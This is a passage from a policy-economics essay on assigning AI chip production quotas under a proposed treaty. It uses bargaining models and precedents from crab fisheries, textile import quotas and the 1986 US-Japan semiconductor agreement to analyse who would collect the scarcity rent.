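The exemption for small orders was another weakness. A buyer could import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a license, and the chips didn't count against the country's cap. Thirty buyers who each ordered that amount would have imported about 51,000, slightly more than the cap. The EU's experience with mailbox companies suggests that some of those buyers might not have been real businesses.

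Nobody found out how well the rule would work, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it. Companies had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The rule stayed in the regulations until the Commerce Department formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026.

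The replacement sets no national totals. As Morrison Foerster explains, exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers whose parent company is American. Washington can therefore still limit what these countries receive without announcing a total.

In between, the Commerce Department considered basing the requirements on the size of an order. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) summarizes reports by Reuters and Bloomberg on a draft from early 2026. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a fairly simple review. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 might have needed assurances from its government. If one company owned more than 200,000 in one country, that country's government would have had to make security commitments and invest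 in American AI infrastructure. By CSIS's conversion, 200,000 GB300s equal about 760,000 H100s, or 15 times the old country cap.

The draft US rule on AI exports treated states as guarantors for their largest companies. A chip treaty could do the same and hold a state responsible only for its few biggest producers, which would cover most of the output with much less paperwork. Chipmakers' shares fell when the draft leaked, and a White House official told Axios that it didn't reflect the president's views. The government withdrew it on March 13 without giving details, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

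### When the state is also the police

State-held quotas have an advantage in enforcement because a government can search offices, demand sales records and prosecute executives. An international inspector can usually do none of these things. If Nvidia or Huawei tried to hide chips, its own government would be better placed than anyone else to catch it.

But the government may want the extra chips as much as the company does. It collects taxes on the sales, its voters work in the plants, and its military may need the computing power. If a state secretly exceeds its quota, it doesn't have to fear the police as a company would, because it controls them.

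In their plan to move AI chips into declared data centers, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could deliberately undermine its own search for undeclared chips. As a backup, they rely on foreign intelligence and challenge inspections, in which one member demands access to a suspicious site in another. In the draft, the Executive Council approves these inspections. If its consensus rule applies to them too, the United States or China could block a search of its own plants.

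National laws can also block inspections. The 1998 act that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent requires American companies to admit chemical weapons inspectors, but lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A president could easily refuse inspection of a fab that makes chips for the Pentagon on the same grounds.

The ozone treaty offers a clear case of failed national enforcement. Developing countries had to stop making CFC-11 by 2010, but some factories in eastern China later made it illegally. Scientists discovered in 2018 that global emissions were rising, and air measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to that region. China then cracked down, and emissions fell. Chinese officials may not have known about the factories. Outsiders found out only because the gas had drifted across the border, and AI chips leave no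 such trace.

A national total also cannot be verified without the records of individual plants and companies. If Washington reported that its firms had made 20 million H100-equivalents, international inspectors would need the same access to packaging plants as under a foundry quota to check the figure. Comparing each state's exports with its partners' imports would help, but only for chips that cross a border. Chips that China made and installed at home would never appear in another country's records.

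The state layer is therefore a useful addition to counting chips in the plants, and a poor replacement for it.

### A quota holder that can't sign

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but can't join most treaties. It has no seat at the United Nations, most governments don't recognize it as a state, and China claims it as its own territory. If quotas went to the countries where chips are made, Taiwan would hold the largest share, but China would not allow it to sign the treaty.

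Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan isn't treated as a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. For chips, Taiwan would declare that it accepts the chip treaty's principles and open TSMC's plants to routine and challenge inspections.

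This would probably solve the problem of access, which matters most for verification. The nuclear arrangement has lasted over fifty years despite the dispute over Taiwan's status, but it depended on American pressure. In 1988, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected to the United States, and Washington pushed Taiwan to shut down its largest research reactor. Beijing might not want Washington to play the same role for chips, since many of TSMC's biggest customers are American.

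Taiwan would also have to accept more under a chip quota than it does under nuclear safeguards. The IAEA checks that Taiwan diverts no nuclear material to weapons, so there is no amount to negotiate. A chip quota would require negotiating a number, perhaps every year. The draft lets the Executive Council invite others to its discussions, but Taiwan wouldn't be a party to the agreement, so others would decide the output of its most important industry.

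Other rules in the draft would cause trouble too, such as Article VI's presumption against selling chipmaking equipment to states or entities outside the treaty. Read literally, this presumption could stop the Dutch company ASML from supplying TSMC with the machines it needs to print its most advanced chips. To avoid this, a special arrangement would have to treat Taiwan as a member for trade purposes.

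Fishing offers a closer precedent for the quota itself. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, whose members include China, sets a bigeye tuna catch limit for Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei. Taiwan takes part as a "fishing entity", a category that avoids the question of whether it is a state. A chip treaty could create a "manufacturing entity" in the same way. China has accepted this arrangement for tuna, but it may be much less willing to accept it for an industry it considers vital to its security.

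Negotiators could also make Taiwan's quota less important by counting chips where companies design or install them. Taiwan would then need only a small quota, and TSMC would make most of its chips under other countries' quotas. The treaty would still need something like the nuclear arrangement to let inspectors into TSMC's plants, but nobody would have to agree on how many chips Taiwan was entitled to make.

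## Who collects the scarcity rent under each assignment?

The choice of quota holder largely decides who collects the scarcity rent. In an invented example, suppose the cap allows 1 million chips of one kind this year, buyers would pay $35,000 for the last one, and each costs $10,000 to make, including ordinary profits for every company involved. The rent is then $25,000 a chip, or $25 billion in total.

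### Why the price can be the same either way

Climate economists have studied a similar choice. A government can limit carbon upstream, at the refineries that make fuel, or downstream, at the cars that burn it. *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy* (Mansur 2012) explains that both rules lead to the same output and the same final price if a gallon always releases the same amount of carbon, a condition called fixed proportions. In its simplest form, the result also assumes that the rule covers every producer and that no firm is big enough to influence prices.

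In a simple example, many foundries and designers compete, and each chip costs the foundry $6,000 and the designer another $4,000. Only a million chips can be made, and at that quantity the last buyer will pay $35,000. If foundries hold the quotas, designers bid against each other until a foundry can charge $31,000 to make a chip, so foundries collect the $25,000 scarcity rent. If designers hold the quotas, foundries compete for their orders and charge only $6,000, so designers collect the rent. The chip sells for $35,000 either way, so a cloud company that buys all its chips would have no reason to prefer one assignment.

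The price and output can be the same even if both companies are monopolists. Mansur works through a chain in which one monopolist sells to another, which sells to the public. In chip terms, let q be the number of chips, w the foundry's price, p the final price, c and k the two companies' costs, and s and t what the foundry and the designer must each pay for a permit per chip:

foundry's profit = wq − c(q) − sq

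designer's profit = p(q)q − wq − k(q) − tq

The designer picks the output that maximizes its profit at the foundry's price, and the foundry sets its price knowing how the designer will respond. Together, these choices give the following condition, in which the primes stand for rates of change as output rises:

p + 3p′q + p″q² − c′ − k′ − k″q = s + t

Output and price depend only on the sum of the foundry's and designer's permit costs, so moving a $1,000 charge from the foundry to the designer changes neither. This also means that Nvidia would not mark up any charge on TSMC several times over, contrary to a common worry.

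Similarly, in a competitive permit market, permits end up with the firms that value them most, whoever received them first, so the first allocation only determines who gets paid. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2010) credits the proof to Montgomery's *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972).

Governments can use free permits to win political support. When Congress designed the American sulfur dioxide market in 1990, it gave extra allowances to power companies in Ohio, which depended on high-sulfur coal, and Ohio's Senator John Glenn backed the law. Negotiators of a chip treaty could try to win over TSMC or Nvidia with free production quotas.

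If all this held for AI chips, governments could apply the cap where inspections are cheapest. Mansur contrasts about 150 American refineries with more than 244 million vehicles. For chips, the same reasoning favors the foundries.

### Which assumptions fail for AI chips

The treaty is unlikely to cover every chip producer. If China stayed out, the higher world price would make Huawei's chips more profitable, and part of the rent would go to Huawei and the fabs that serve it. Mansur advises regulating the stage of production at which unregulated suppliers respond least to a higher price. That stage is probably chip fabrication, because a new advanced fab takes years to build, while an existing fab can start making a new designer's chip much sooner.

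Fixed proportions hold only if the quota counts computing power. In Mansur's example, charging power companies for the sulfur in their coal would push them toward low-sulfur coal but give them no reason to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur after the coal has burned. A wafer quota similarly doesn't count the speed of the chips on each wafer, so a designer that doubled the speed of its die would collect part of the rent even if TSMC held the quota.

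The assumption that no firm can influence prices fails most clearly. Both companies in Mansur's chain of monopolists take the permit cost as given, but a company that holds most of the permits can change that cost. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) models a permit market with one such firm. As Hahn and Stavins summarize the result, a dominant seller holds permits back to raise their price, and a dominant buyer buys fewer to keep the price down. The firm has a reason to do one or the other unless it starts with exactly the number of permits it wants to use.

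If TSMC held the whole quota of 1 million chips but made only 900,000, it would earn more as long as the rent rose above about $27,800 a chip. That requires the final price to rise by 8% when supply falls by 10%, which is plausible if buyers badly need chips. People who support the cap because they fear AI might not mind the lower output, but TSMC, rather than the treaty, would then set the limit on world output.

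### Splitting $25,000

When only a few companies can make a deal, the price depends on bargaining. Economists often use a formula named after the mathematician John Nash. Each side receives its fallback, which is what it would earn if the talks failed, plus a share of what remains:

payoff = own fallback + bargaining weight × (surplus − both fallbacks)

The two weights add up to 1, so with equal weights each side gets half of the remainder.

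A quota matters in this formula because it changes the fallbacks. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore treat a firm as the assets its owners control. A quota is an asset of this kind, because a holder that dislikes one partner's terms can take the quota to another.

Suppose the foundry holds the quota and is bargaining with a designer over $25,000 of rent per chip. A rival designer has already offered the foundry $20,000, so the foundry can get that much without a deal. The first designer would get nothing, because it can't make the chip without quota. They split the remaining $5,000 equally, so the foundry gets $22,500 and the designer gets $2,500.

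If the designer holds the quota instead, it could have a second foundry make the chip less efficiently and still keep $18,000. The first foundry could use its machines for other work worth $2,000. These fallbacks add up to $20,000, which again leaves $5,000 to split evenly, so the foundry gets $4,500 and the designer gets $20,500. Over a million chips, moving the quota from the foundry to the designer shifts $18 billion to the designer.

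Without a second foundry, the designer's fallback drops to zero, leaving $23,000 to split. The foundry gets $13,500 and the designer gets $11,500. A designer that depends on one foundry therefore collects less than half of the rent even when it holds the whole quota.

If there were only one foundry and one designer, they would split the money this way whichever held the quota, since either could block the deal. A foundry gains from holding the quota only because other designers want it too.

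The equal weights are a guess. If the foundry holds the quota and has the rival's offer, it gets between $20,000 and $25,000 whatever the weights. If the designer holds the quota and has no other foundry to use, the foundry could get anywhere from $2,000 to $25,000, depending on the weights. Predictions about a designer quota are therefore much less certain as long as TSMC has no close competitor.

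Google would bargain with TSMC in much the same way over its TPUs, although it mostly uses them itself. Its rent would be what it saves by using a TPU instead of buying an equivalent Nvidia chip at the scarcity price.

### If a state auctions the permits

A state that gives permits away leaves the rent to the companies, which split it as described above. If it auctions the permits, it collects part of the rent.

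Suppose the rival's chip yields $20,000 of rent in total, all of which the rival had offered the foundry. With only one foundry, the same formula implies that the rival would keep $9,000 of this if it had a permit, so it would bid up to $9,000 for one. The permit is worth $11,500 to the first designer, which can win the auction by bidding just over $9,000. After paying for the permit and giving the foundry the $13,500 it still demands, the designer is left with about $2,500.

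If a second foundry would leave the rival $13,000, a permit is worth $15,500 to the rival, and the auction price rises to $15,500.

| Who receives the permit | Foundry gets | Designer gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry, for free | $22,500 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Designer, for free, with one foundry | $13,500 | $11,500 | $0 |
| Designer, for free, with two foundries | $4,500 | $20,500 | $0 |
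| Designer, by auction, with one foundry | $13,500 | $2,500 | $9,000 |
| Designer, by auction, with two foundries | $4,500 | $5,000 | $15,500 |

Only the designer pays in the auction. It has already bought the permit by the time it negotiates with the foundry, so it can't use that expense to argue for a lower price.

A government could auction the permits to foundries instead, but TSMC would have few serious competitors and could win at close to the minimum price. In the example, a permit is worth $20,500 to the foundry, its $22,500 minus the $2,000 of other work it gives up. A minimum price of $20,000 would collect most of the rent, but at $21,000 the permit would go unused. The government would have to estimate the rent quite accurately, and the companies would have a strong incentive to mislead it.

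Free permits wouldn't make chips cheaper. A designer that paid nothing for its permit would still charge $35,000, because buyers would still pay it. Mansur notes an exception for electric utilities, whose regulators might not let them charge customers for permits the utilities received for free. A government could similarly attach a price ceiling to free chip permits. The rent would then go to the buyers who got chips, and officials or chip companies would have to choose those buyers.

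The choice also affects newcomers. Hahn and Stavins point out that a company with many free permits can easily sell them to help fund investment. Free permits based on past production would give Nvidia that advantage over a startup. An auction would remove the advantage, but the startup would have to pay for permits long before it had chips to sell. Letting winning bidders pay when their chips ship would reduce that problem.

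Companies may also ask for exemptions, which are worth as much as free permits. Williams (2012), in *Comment on "Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy"*, argues that how easily they get them depends on where in the supply chain the rule applies. A rule for cars can exempt old cars, but a rule for refineries can't easily do so, because refiners don't know which cars will burn their fuel. Similarly, a state that gave permits to designers could quietly exempt one that supplies its military. That would be harder under a foundry quota, because the designer's wafers would run on the same lines and count toward the same total as everyone else's.

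### Quotas that companies can sell

If companies can't sell permits, some permits go to less valuable chips. Suppose the state gives a permit to the rival, whose chip yields $20,000 of rent, while the first designer's yields $25,000. If the rival can't sell the permit, it makes its own chip and $5,000 of rent is lost. With sales allowed, the first designer will pay up to $11,500 for the permit, which is worth $9,000 to the rival, so the rival can collect rent by selling the permit instead of making a chip.

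Being able to sell its permit strengthens a designer against TSMC only if the buyer can take the permit to a different foundry. Suppose TSMC is the only foundry, and the first designer threatens to sell its permit to the rival for $9,000. The rival would still have to come to TSMC, which would get $11,000 from that deal. The two fallbacks add up to $20,000, the sides split the other $5,000, and TSMC gets $13,500, as before.

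Quota sales between foundries could make things worse. If Samsung and Intel each had a small quota, designers could use them as a second option, so TSMC would have a reason to buy those quotas. Hahn and Stavins describe research on this tactic, in which a dominant firm buys extra permits to raise its competitors' costs. Nvidia could do the same to AMD. A treaty that allowed trading would therefore need to limit how much quota one company could hold, and regulators would have to cancel or reissue unused quota.

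Expiry dates also affect who collects the rent. Because a chip takes months to make, a designer whose permit expires in December must agree on terms with a foundry by about the middle of the year. A foundry could wait until the designer was running out of time. Permits valid for two or three years would make this threat much weaker.

### How TSMC could favor some designers

A foundry that held the quota would decide whose chips got made, and it might not sell everything to the highest bidder. In the example, the rival's offer raises the foundry's income from $13,500 to $22,500 a chip, so the foundry would want to keep the rival in business. TSMC might give AMD or Amazon some quota on easy terms to keep Nvidia from becoming its only important customer. It could also give less to a designer that moved other orders to Samsung.

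TSMC already rations its capacity, because its advanced plants are full. According to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, supply of CoWoS packaging falls about 20% short of demand, and designers negotiate more than a year ahead to secure it. The article also gives Morgan Stanley's forecast of how many packaging wafers each company will need:

| Company | 2026 | Share | 2027 | Share |
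|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | 56% | 1,200,000 | 45% |
| Broadcom | 300,000 | 22% | 484,000 | 18% |
| AMD | 130,000 | 9% | 530,000 | 20% |
| Amazon's chip projects | 88,000 | 6% | 126,000 | 5% |
| MediaTek | 40,000 | 3% | 180,000 | 7% |
| All major customers | 1,384,000 | 100% | 2,682,000 | 100% |

Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a similar estimate of 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2026. Morgan Stanley's numbers cover more than AI chips, and some of the packaging happens outside TSMC. More than half of AMD's growth comes from server processors, which are mostly packaged by other companies. Even so, Nvidia's falling share suggests TSMC will have more strong bidders to choose from, which would make a foundry quota more valuable to TSMC.

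So far, companies that commit money early have done best. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* cites the research firm TrendForce's finding that Nvidia noticed the shortage early and reserved wafers, packaging and memory, while Google ran into delays. Nvidia's supply commitments have since risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that some TSMC customers may soon have to pay in advance.

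TSMC's allocation can still change. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Amazon had gained 3-nanometer capacity, although Nvidia and Apple still dominated. If TSMC allocated quotas the same way, a startup with a good chip but little cash would be among the last to receive one.

A treaty could limit this power by making TSMC auction its quota to designers under published rules. TSMC would keep the rent but lose most of its control over who got the chips. Regulators would also have to watch the other contract terms, since TSMC could still favor a customer through delivery dates or packaging prices.

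### What TSMC and Nvidia earn now

Under the present shortage, designers seem to collect most of the extra profit. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% and an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. In the quarter to September, TSMC had a gross margin of 66.4% and an operating margin of 58.7% on revenue of $46.7 billion (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). TSMC's operating profit from all its customers combined was therefore about $27 billion, roughly a third of Nvidia's.

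Some of this profit is not scarcity rent but a return on Nvidia's chip designs and software, and on TSMC's manufacturing, which nobody else can match. But TSMC could almost certainly charge more than it does, because there would be no shortage if its prices were as high as customers would bear.

TSMC's prices are rising, though slowly compared with the scarcity rent at stake. TSMC raised the price of some 3-nanometer wafers by up to 15% in mid-2026 and plans a further 5 to 10% increase on its advanced processes by early 2027, according to 董 in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*. Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* that customers who want more than they first ordered may pay another 10 to 15%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that packaging prices may also rise.

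Increases of this size would barely affect Nvidia's profit. Its gross margin implies costs of about $29 billion for the quarter. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies and packaging made up a little under 30% of the big four designers' spending on chip components in late 2025. If the same share applied to all of Nvidia's costs, TSMC's part would be about $8.3 billion. A 20% increase would then cost Nvidia $1.7 billion, or about 2% of its operating profit.

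To collect the rent in the example, TSMC would have to raise its wafer prices about thirtyfold. Its 2-nanometer wafers start at about $30,000, which is about $800 per die for a wafer with 38 good dies the size of an H100's. Collecting $22,500 of rent on each chip would mean charging almost $900,000 for that wafer.

TSMC might not dare to charge as much as a quota would let it. It will need its customers after the treaty ends, and it already seems sensitive about its reputation. When its pricing plans for 2027 became public, a spokesperson said its pricing was "not opportunistic" (Sohail (2026), *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*). If TSMC held a quota and kept its price increases modest, most of the rent would go to whichever designers it chose to supply. The bargaining formula probably overstates how much money TSMC would take, and it leaves out the favors TSMC could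 ask for instead.

### What a tight cap would change

TSMC's bargaining power comes partly from its plants running at full capacity, and a tight cap would leave many of them idle. A cap at about a third of current output, enough to replace chips that last five years, would require around 460,000 packaging wafers a year at 2026 levels. The packaging companies ASE, SPIL and Amkor expect to have capacity for 80,000 wafers a month, or 960,000 a year, by the end of 2027. In principle, designers with quotas could have all their chips packaged without TSMC.

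They would find it much harder to replace TSMC's fabs. In early 2026, TSMC had about 73% of the world's foundry revenue and Samsung had 7%. Moving a chip to another foundry also means redesigning it for a different process, which can take a year or more. But Broadcom agreed in July to have Samsung make AI chips, and Google has been discussing Samsung's 4-nanometer process. Designers may therefore be moving from the one-foundry case toward the two-foundry case, which in the example would raise their share from $11,500 to as much as $20,500. A designer could benefit without moving its chips, as long as TSMC believed it could move them.

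Memory makers could claim some of the rent too. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. If a foundry, a designer and a memory maker were all irreplaceable and had no fallbacks, an equal split would give each about $8,300 a chip. But a tight cap would leave SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron with far more high-bandwidth memory capacity than anyone needed. Unless a chip worked with only one company's memory, the three would have to compete on price and would probably earn less per chip than they do now.

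## Who gained when other industries assigned quotas along a supply chain?

The bargaining examples, in which a quota moved billions of dollars between a foundry and a designer, used invented numbers. But governments have placed real quotas at different points in supply chains, and economists have tried to work out who gained.

### Crab boats and crab plants

In the Bering Sea off Alaska, US regulators gave quotas both to the boats that catch crab and to the companies that process it, which is a little like giving quotas to both Nvidia and TSMC.

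Until 2005, boats raced to catch crab before the season closed. The seasons for red king crab and snow crab lasted less than a month, so processors needed big plants to handle the rush. According to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *17-Year Program Review for the Crab Rationalization Management Program* (2024), an association of boat owners asked each processor for a price offer before the season, and the boats stayed in port until one was acceptable. The other processors then usually matched it, because owners could sell to any buyer.

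The new system began in August 2005. *Arbitration system modifications* (2011), an analysis of proposed changes to it, calls it unique partly because processors received quotas too. Regulators gave about 97% of the catching rights to holders of boat licenses and 3% to captains, based on past catches. Processors received rights based on how much crab they had handled.

Of every 100 pounds of crab in an independent boat owner's annual quota, 90 are "Class A" and can go only to a processor with unused processing quota, usually in a particular region. The other 10 are "Class B" and can go to almost any registered processor. Regulators added Class B to give boat owners some leverage over prices. A processor that uses its quota to pressure an owner into handing over Class B crab forfeits the quota.

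Boats and processors then have to match their quotas. For five days after regulators issue the quotas, the two sides match by agreement. After that, a boat owner can make a match by notifying a processor that has enough unused quota.

Regulators issue exactly as much processing quota as Class A quota, which removes most of the competition over price. A processor can't win extra Class A crab by paying more, and it will probably get its full amount even if it pays less, so the program needed another way to set prices.

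Boat owners and processors jointly hire an expert, who publishes a non-binding formula for the price processors pay for the catch, as a fraction of the wholesale price. If an owner and a processor can't agree, only the owner can call in an arbitrator. Each side submits an offer, and the arbitrator must pick one of them. If the owner asks for $7 a pound and the processor offers $6, the arbitrator can't choose $6.50. An extreme offer is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate.

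### The case for giving processors a quota

Matulich (2002), an economist, told Congress that giving fishing quotas only to boats harms processors. He cited evidence from New Zealand's quotas and a model he had published in 1996 with Mittelhammer and Reberte.

Suppose a processor sells crab for $5 a pound and spends $1 a pound on labor and other running costs. During the race to catch crab, its plant is full and it pays boats $3 a pound, which leaves $1 toward the cost of the building. Quotas end the race, so boats can spread the same catch over several months, and much of the processors' capacity stands idle. A processor with an empty plant would rather pay $3.90 than get no crab, since any price below $4 leaves some money after running costs. Processors therefore bid against each other until the boats receive almost the whole dollar that used to pay for the plants. Plant owners can't avoid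 this loss if their plants have no other use.

Critics could accept that processors might lose money and still argue that this justified compensation at most, and that a permanent claim on the catch would harm competition. The US Justice Department's antitrust division advised against processor quotas in 2003 for that reason.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. When British Columbia ended its race for halibut, companies could sell more of the fish fresh, at a higher price. Some of the boats' gain could therefore have come from a better product rather than at the processors' expense, although companies that had invested in freezing and storage still lost business. The argument also assumes that processors compete. In a model of the Atlantic herring fishery, quotas for boats could leave fishermen worse off where processors have market power.

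That last objection matters most for AI chips. In Matulich's analysis, processors lose because a boat can sell its crab to another processor, but a chip designer with a quota usually has no equally good foundry to switch to.

### What the crab reviews found

The official reviews contain some good clues about how the profits were divided, but they don't give a simple split. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council cautions that the boats' share of wholesale revenue is a poor guide to profit, because costs change for both boats and processors.

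Boat owners have done well in arbitration. In the council's list of cases, which may be incomplete, arbitrators chose the boat owners' offer in about a dozen price disputes and the processors' offer in two. This record overstates the boat owners' advantage, because only they can start a case and they presumably start the ones they expect to win. Nobody reported any arbitration between the 2014 and 2020 seasons. The review suggests that outcomes may have become predictable enough for the two sides to settle, so the threat of arbitration could affect prices even when nobody uses it.

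Processors also complain that the arbitration benchmark, a ratio of gross prices, leaves out their rising wages. At the median plant, the labor cost of processing snow crab rose from about 16 cents a pound in 2009 to 30 cents in 2022, after inflation. If the boats' share of the wholesale price stays the same, the processor pays the whole increase. An arbitrator can consider costs but doesn't have to follow any particular rule for doing so.

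The clearest winners are people who own catching rights, whether or not they fish. Many lease their quota to other boats' operators. Cooperatives ask members to charge no more than 65% of the crab's value for red king crab and 50% for snow crab, after deducting certain costs. At the maximum rate, an operator who lands $100,000 of red king crab under a leased quota might pay the quota's owner $65,000, leaving $35,000 for the boat and its crew. Operators usually deduct the lease payment before calculating the crew's pay, and the crew's share of the catch's value has fallen since the program began.

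Processing quotas did less to keep plants open. According to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *BSAI Crab 10-Year Review* (2017), regulators issued them to protect processors' investments. But IntraFish, a trade publication, reported that the review found the numbers of plants and boats were still declining. The number of plants processing snow crab fell from 14 in 2009 to 7 in 2022. A later review attributes the decline mainly to weak markets and low catch limits. Quotas can't prevent either, since they guarantee a processor a percentage of the catch but not a minimum amount.

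Some processing quota also now belongs to owners who have no plant and pay others to process their crab. Matching can tie a boat to a failing company. In the 2023–24 season, some boats delivered crab to a processor they had matched with and still hadn't been paid when the review came out.

### Copying the crab system for chips

A chip treaty could give TSMC a quota for making AI chips and give designers matching quotas for ordering them. Since TSMC has so little competition, the treaty would probably also need a price formula, which would determine who got the rent.

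A formula based on the current split would favor Nvidia. By the earlier estimates, TSMC receives roughly 7% of Nvidia's revenue, so it would receive only about $1,800 of a $25,000 scarcity rent. The formula wouldn't work for a TPU that Google keeps for itself, because there is no sale price to divide.

An advanced packaging plant is probably the closest equivalent to a crab plant. Both are specialized and would stand partly idle under a tight cap. TSMC's fabs face less of this risk because they can switch to phone chips. If only designers received quotas, Matulich's argument would apply better to packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor than to TSMC's fabs.

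The crab industry also has more processors than the chip industry has leading foundries, with eight still operating in 2022. Regulators normally limit each processor to 30% of the processing quota in a fishery. When one processor stopped handling Tanner crab, the remaining companies couldn't process the whole catch without exceeding the limit, and regulators had to introduce an exemption in 2016. TSMC does about 90% of advanced fabrication, so it would start at three times such a limit.

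### Shirts from Hong Kong

From 1974 to 1994, the Multi-Fibre Arrangement allowed rich countries to limit how much clothing and cloth they imported from each developing country. The exporting countries usually handed out the quotas. Hong Kong gave licenses to its exporters, largely according to past sales, and let them trade the licenses with each other.

Most economists assumed that exporters kept all the scarcity rent. If an American store would pay $5 more for a shirt because of the quota, a Hong Kong company with a license could charge $5 more. The price of a license would then directly measure the rent.

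Krishna, Erzan and Tan (1994), in *Rent Sharing in the Multi-fibre Arrangement*, tested this assumption by comparing prices in the two places. If exporters kept the whole rent, the following should hold:

US price = Hong Kong price + license price + tariff and transport costs

Suppose a shirt costs $8 in Hong Kong, the license costs $2, and tariffs and transport add $3. The American price should then be $13. If a comparable shirt sells for $16, the American importer must be keeping another $3 of rent beyond the license price. The exporter gets $2 of the $5 total rent, or 40%.

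Those numbers are invented, but real data on clothing from Hong Kong suggest that American importers also kept a substantial part of the rent. The result held even after the economists corrected for differences in quality and for the way the statistics group different garments together.

The method's weakness is that it treats whatever is left over as the importer's rent. If a shirt in the American data reached stores faster than the Hong Kong one, or was better in a way the correction missed, some of the $3 could be payment for that. The study is good evidence that exporters didn't keep all the rent, but weaker evidence of how much they lost.

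A likely explanation is that American buyers were large and could choose among many suppliers. Exporters need an order to use a license, so if every big buyer offers a low price, they won't pay much for one. The license price then reflects only the part of the rent they expect to keep. The same thing happened in the auction example with one foundry, where a permit sold for about $9,000 although the chip carried $25,000 of rent. A treaty body that used permit prices to judge the value of extra chips could badly underestimate it.

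AI chips also have powerful buyers, including Nvidia and the big cloud companies. But Nvidia can't switch suppliers as easily as an American clothing importer could, so TSMC would probably keep more of the rent than Hong Kong's exporters did. A small chip designer with a quota would be more like those exporters. If a startup could sell its chips only to Microsoft, Amazon or Google, those buyers could take much of the rent by offering a low price.

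### Memory chips from Japan

The third case comes from the chip industry. By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies dominated the market for DRAM, the working memory of computers (today's HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips). American chipmakers accused them of selling too cheaply, and in 1986 Japan signed an agreement to stop it.

In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin (1996) describes how setting minimum prices turned into control over output. Every quarter, the US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company's sales in the United States. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had to keep prices up, so it held down production and exports. It issued forecasts that served as production targets, and in February 1987 it recommended that companies cut output by 10%.

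MITI had no legal power to enforce its targets, although companies that ignored them could wait longer for export licenses. At first, many chips leaked out through other countries. A car trunk held about 25,000 chips, so a $2 price difference could make a drive across the border from Canada or Mexico worth over $40,000. The Japanese arm of Texas Instruments, an American company, was reportedly one of the least cooperative producers.

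The companies complied after Washington imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese electronics in April 1987. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, because the tariffs showed companies that they should follow the ministry's instructions.

DRAM prices normally fall sharply after a new chip comes out. But the price of a 256-kilobit chip rose almost 60%, from around $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Market analysts estimated that Japanese producers earned $1.2 billion in profit in 1988 on the next generation of DRAM alone. According to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*, the economist Kenneth Flamm of the Brookings Institution estimated that buyers paid more than $100 extra on a $600 computer.

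Irwin also quotes a rough estimate by Hufbauer and Elliott that foreign chipmakers gained $835 million, American chipmakers gained $260 million and buyers lost $1.2 billion. About three-quarters of the producers' gain went to foreign companies, under an agreement that the American industry had lobbied for. The American share went mainly to Texas Instruments and Micron, the only two American companies still selling DRAM on the open market. Higher prices also helped South Korean companies such as Samsung, which the agreement didn't cover, enter the market faster.

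Japanese computer makers also had an advantage. Baldwin (1994) points out in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the minimum prices didn't apply inside Japan, so foreign competitors paid more for their memory. When chips ran short, American companies complained that Japanese producers wouldn't sell them enough, and some suspected revenge. Irwin thinks the producers more likely supplied their long-standing customers first.

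### Was it the agreement or the computer boom?

Economists disagree about how much of the price rise the agreement caused. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a surge in demand from computer makers combined with MITI's cutbacks. By then, the cutbacks had also affected decisions about building new capacity. Tech Monitor published a stronger defense of the agreement, with the complaint that people had begun to blame it for everything that happened in the chip market.

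Flamm puts more weight on collusion. According to *Flawed Policy*, a 1997 Issues in Science and Technology review of his book *Mismanaged Trade*, he argues that the agreement led Japanese producers to form a cartel, which MITI organized at first and the companies later kept going. His evidence includes large differences in DRAM prices between North America, Western Europe and Asia, which he traces to the companies' decisions to invest less in new capacity.

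Baldwin (1990), in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, offers an explanation for rising world chip prices that doesn't depend on a secret deal. A chip factory's costs fall as it gains experience, so companies often sell new chips below current cost to increase volume and make the money back later. A minimum price based on current costs prevents this, so companies have less reason to build capacity, and prices rise.

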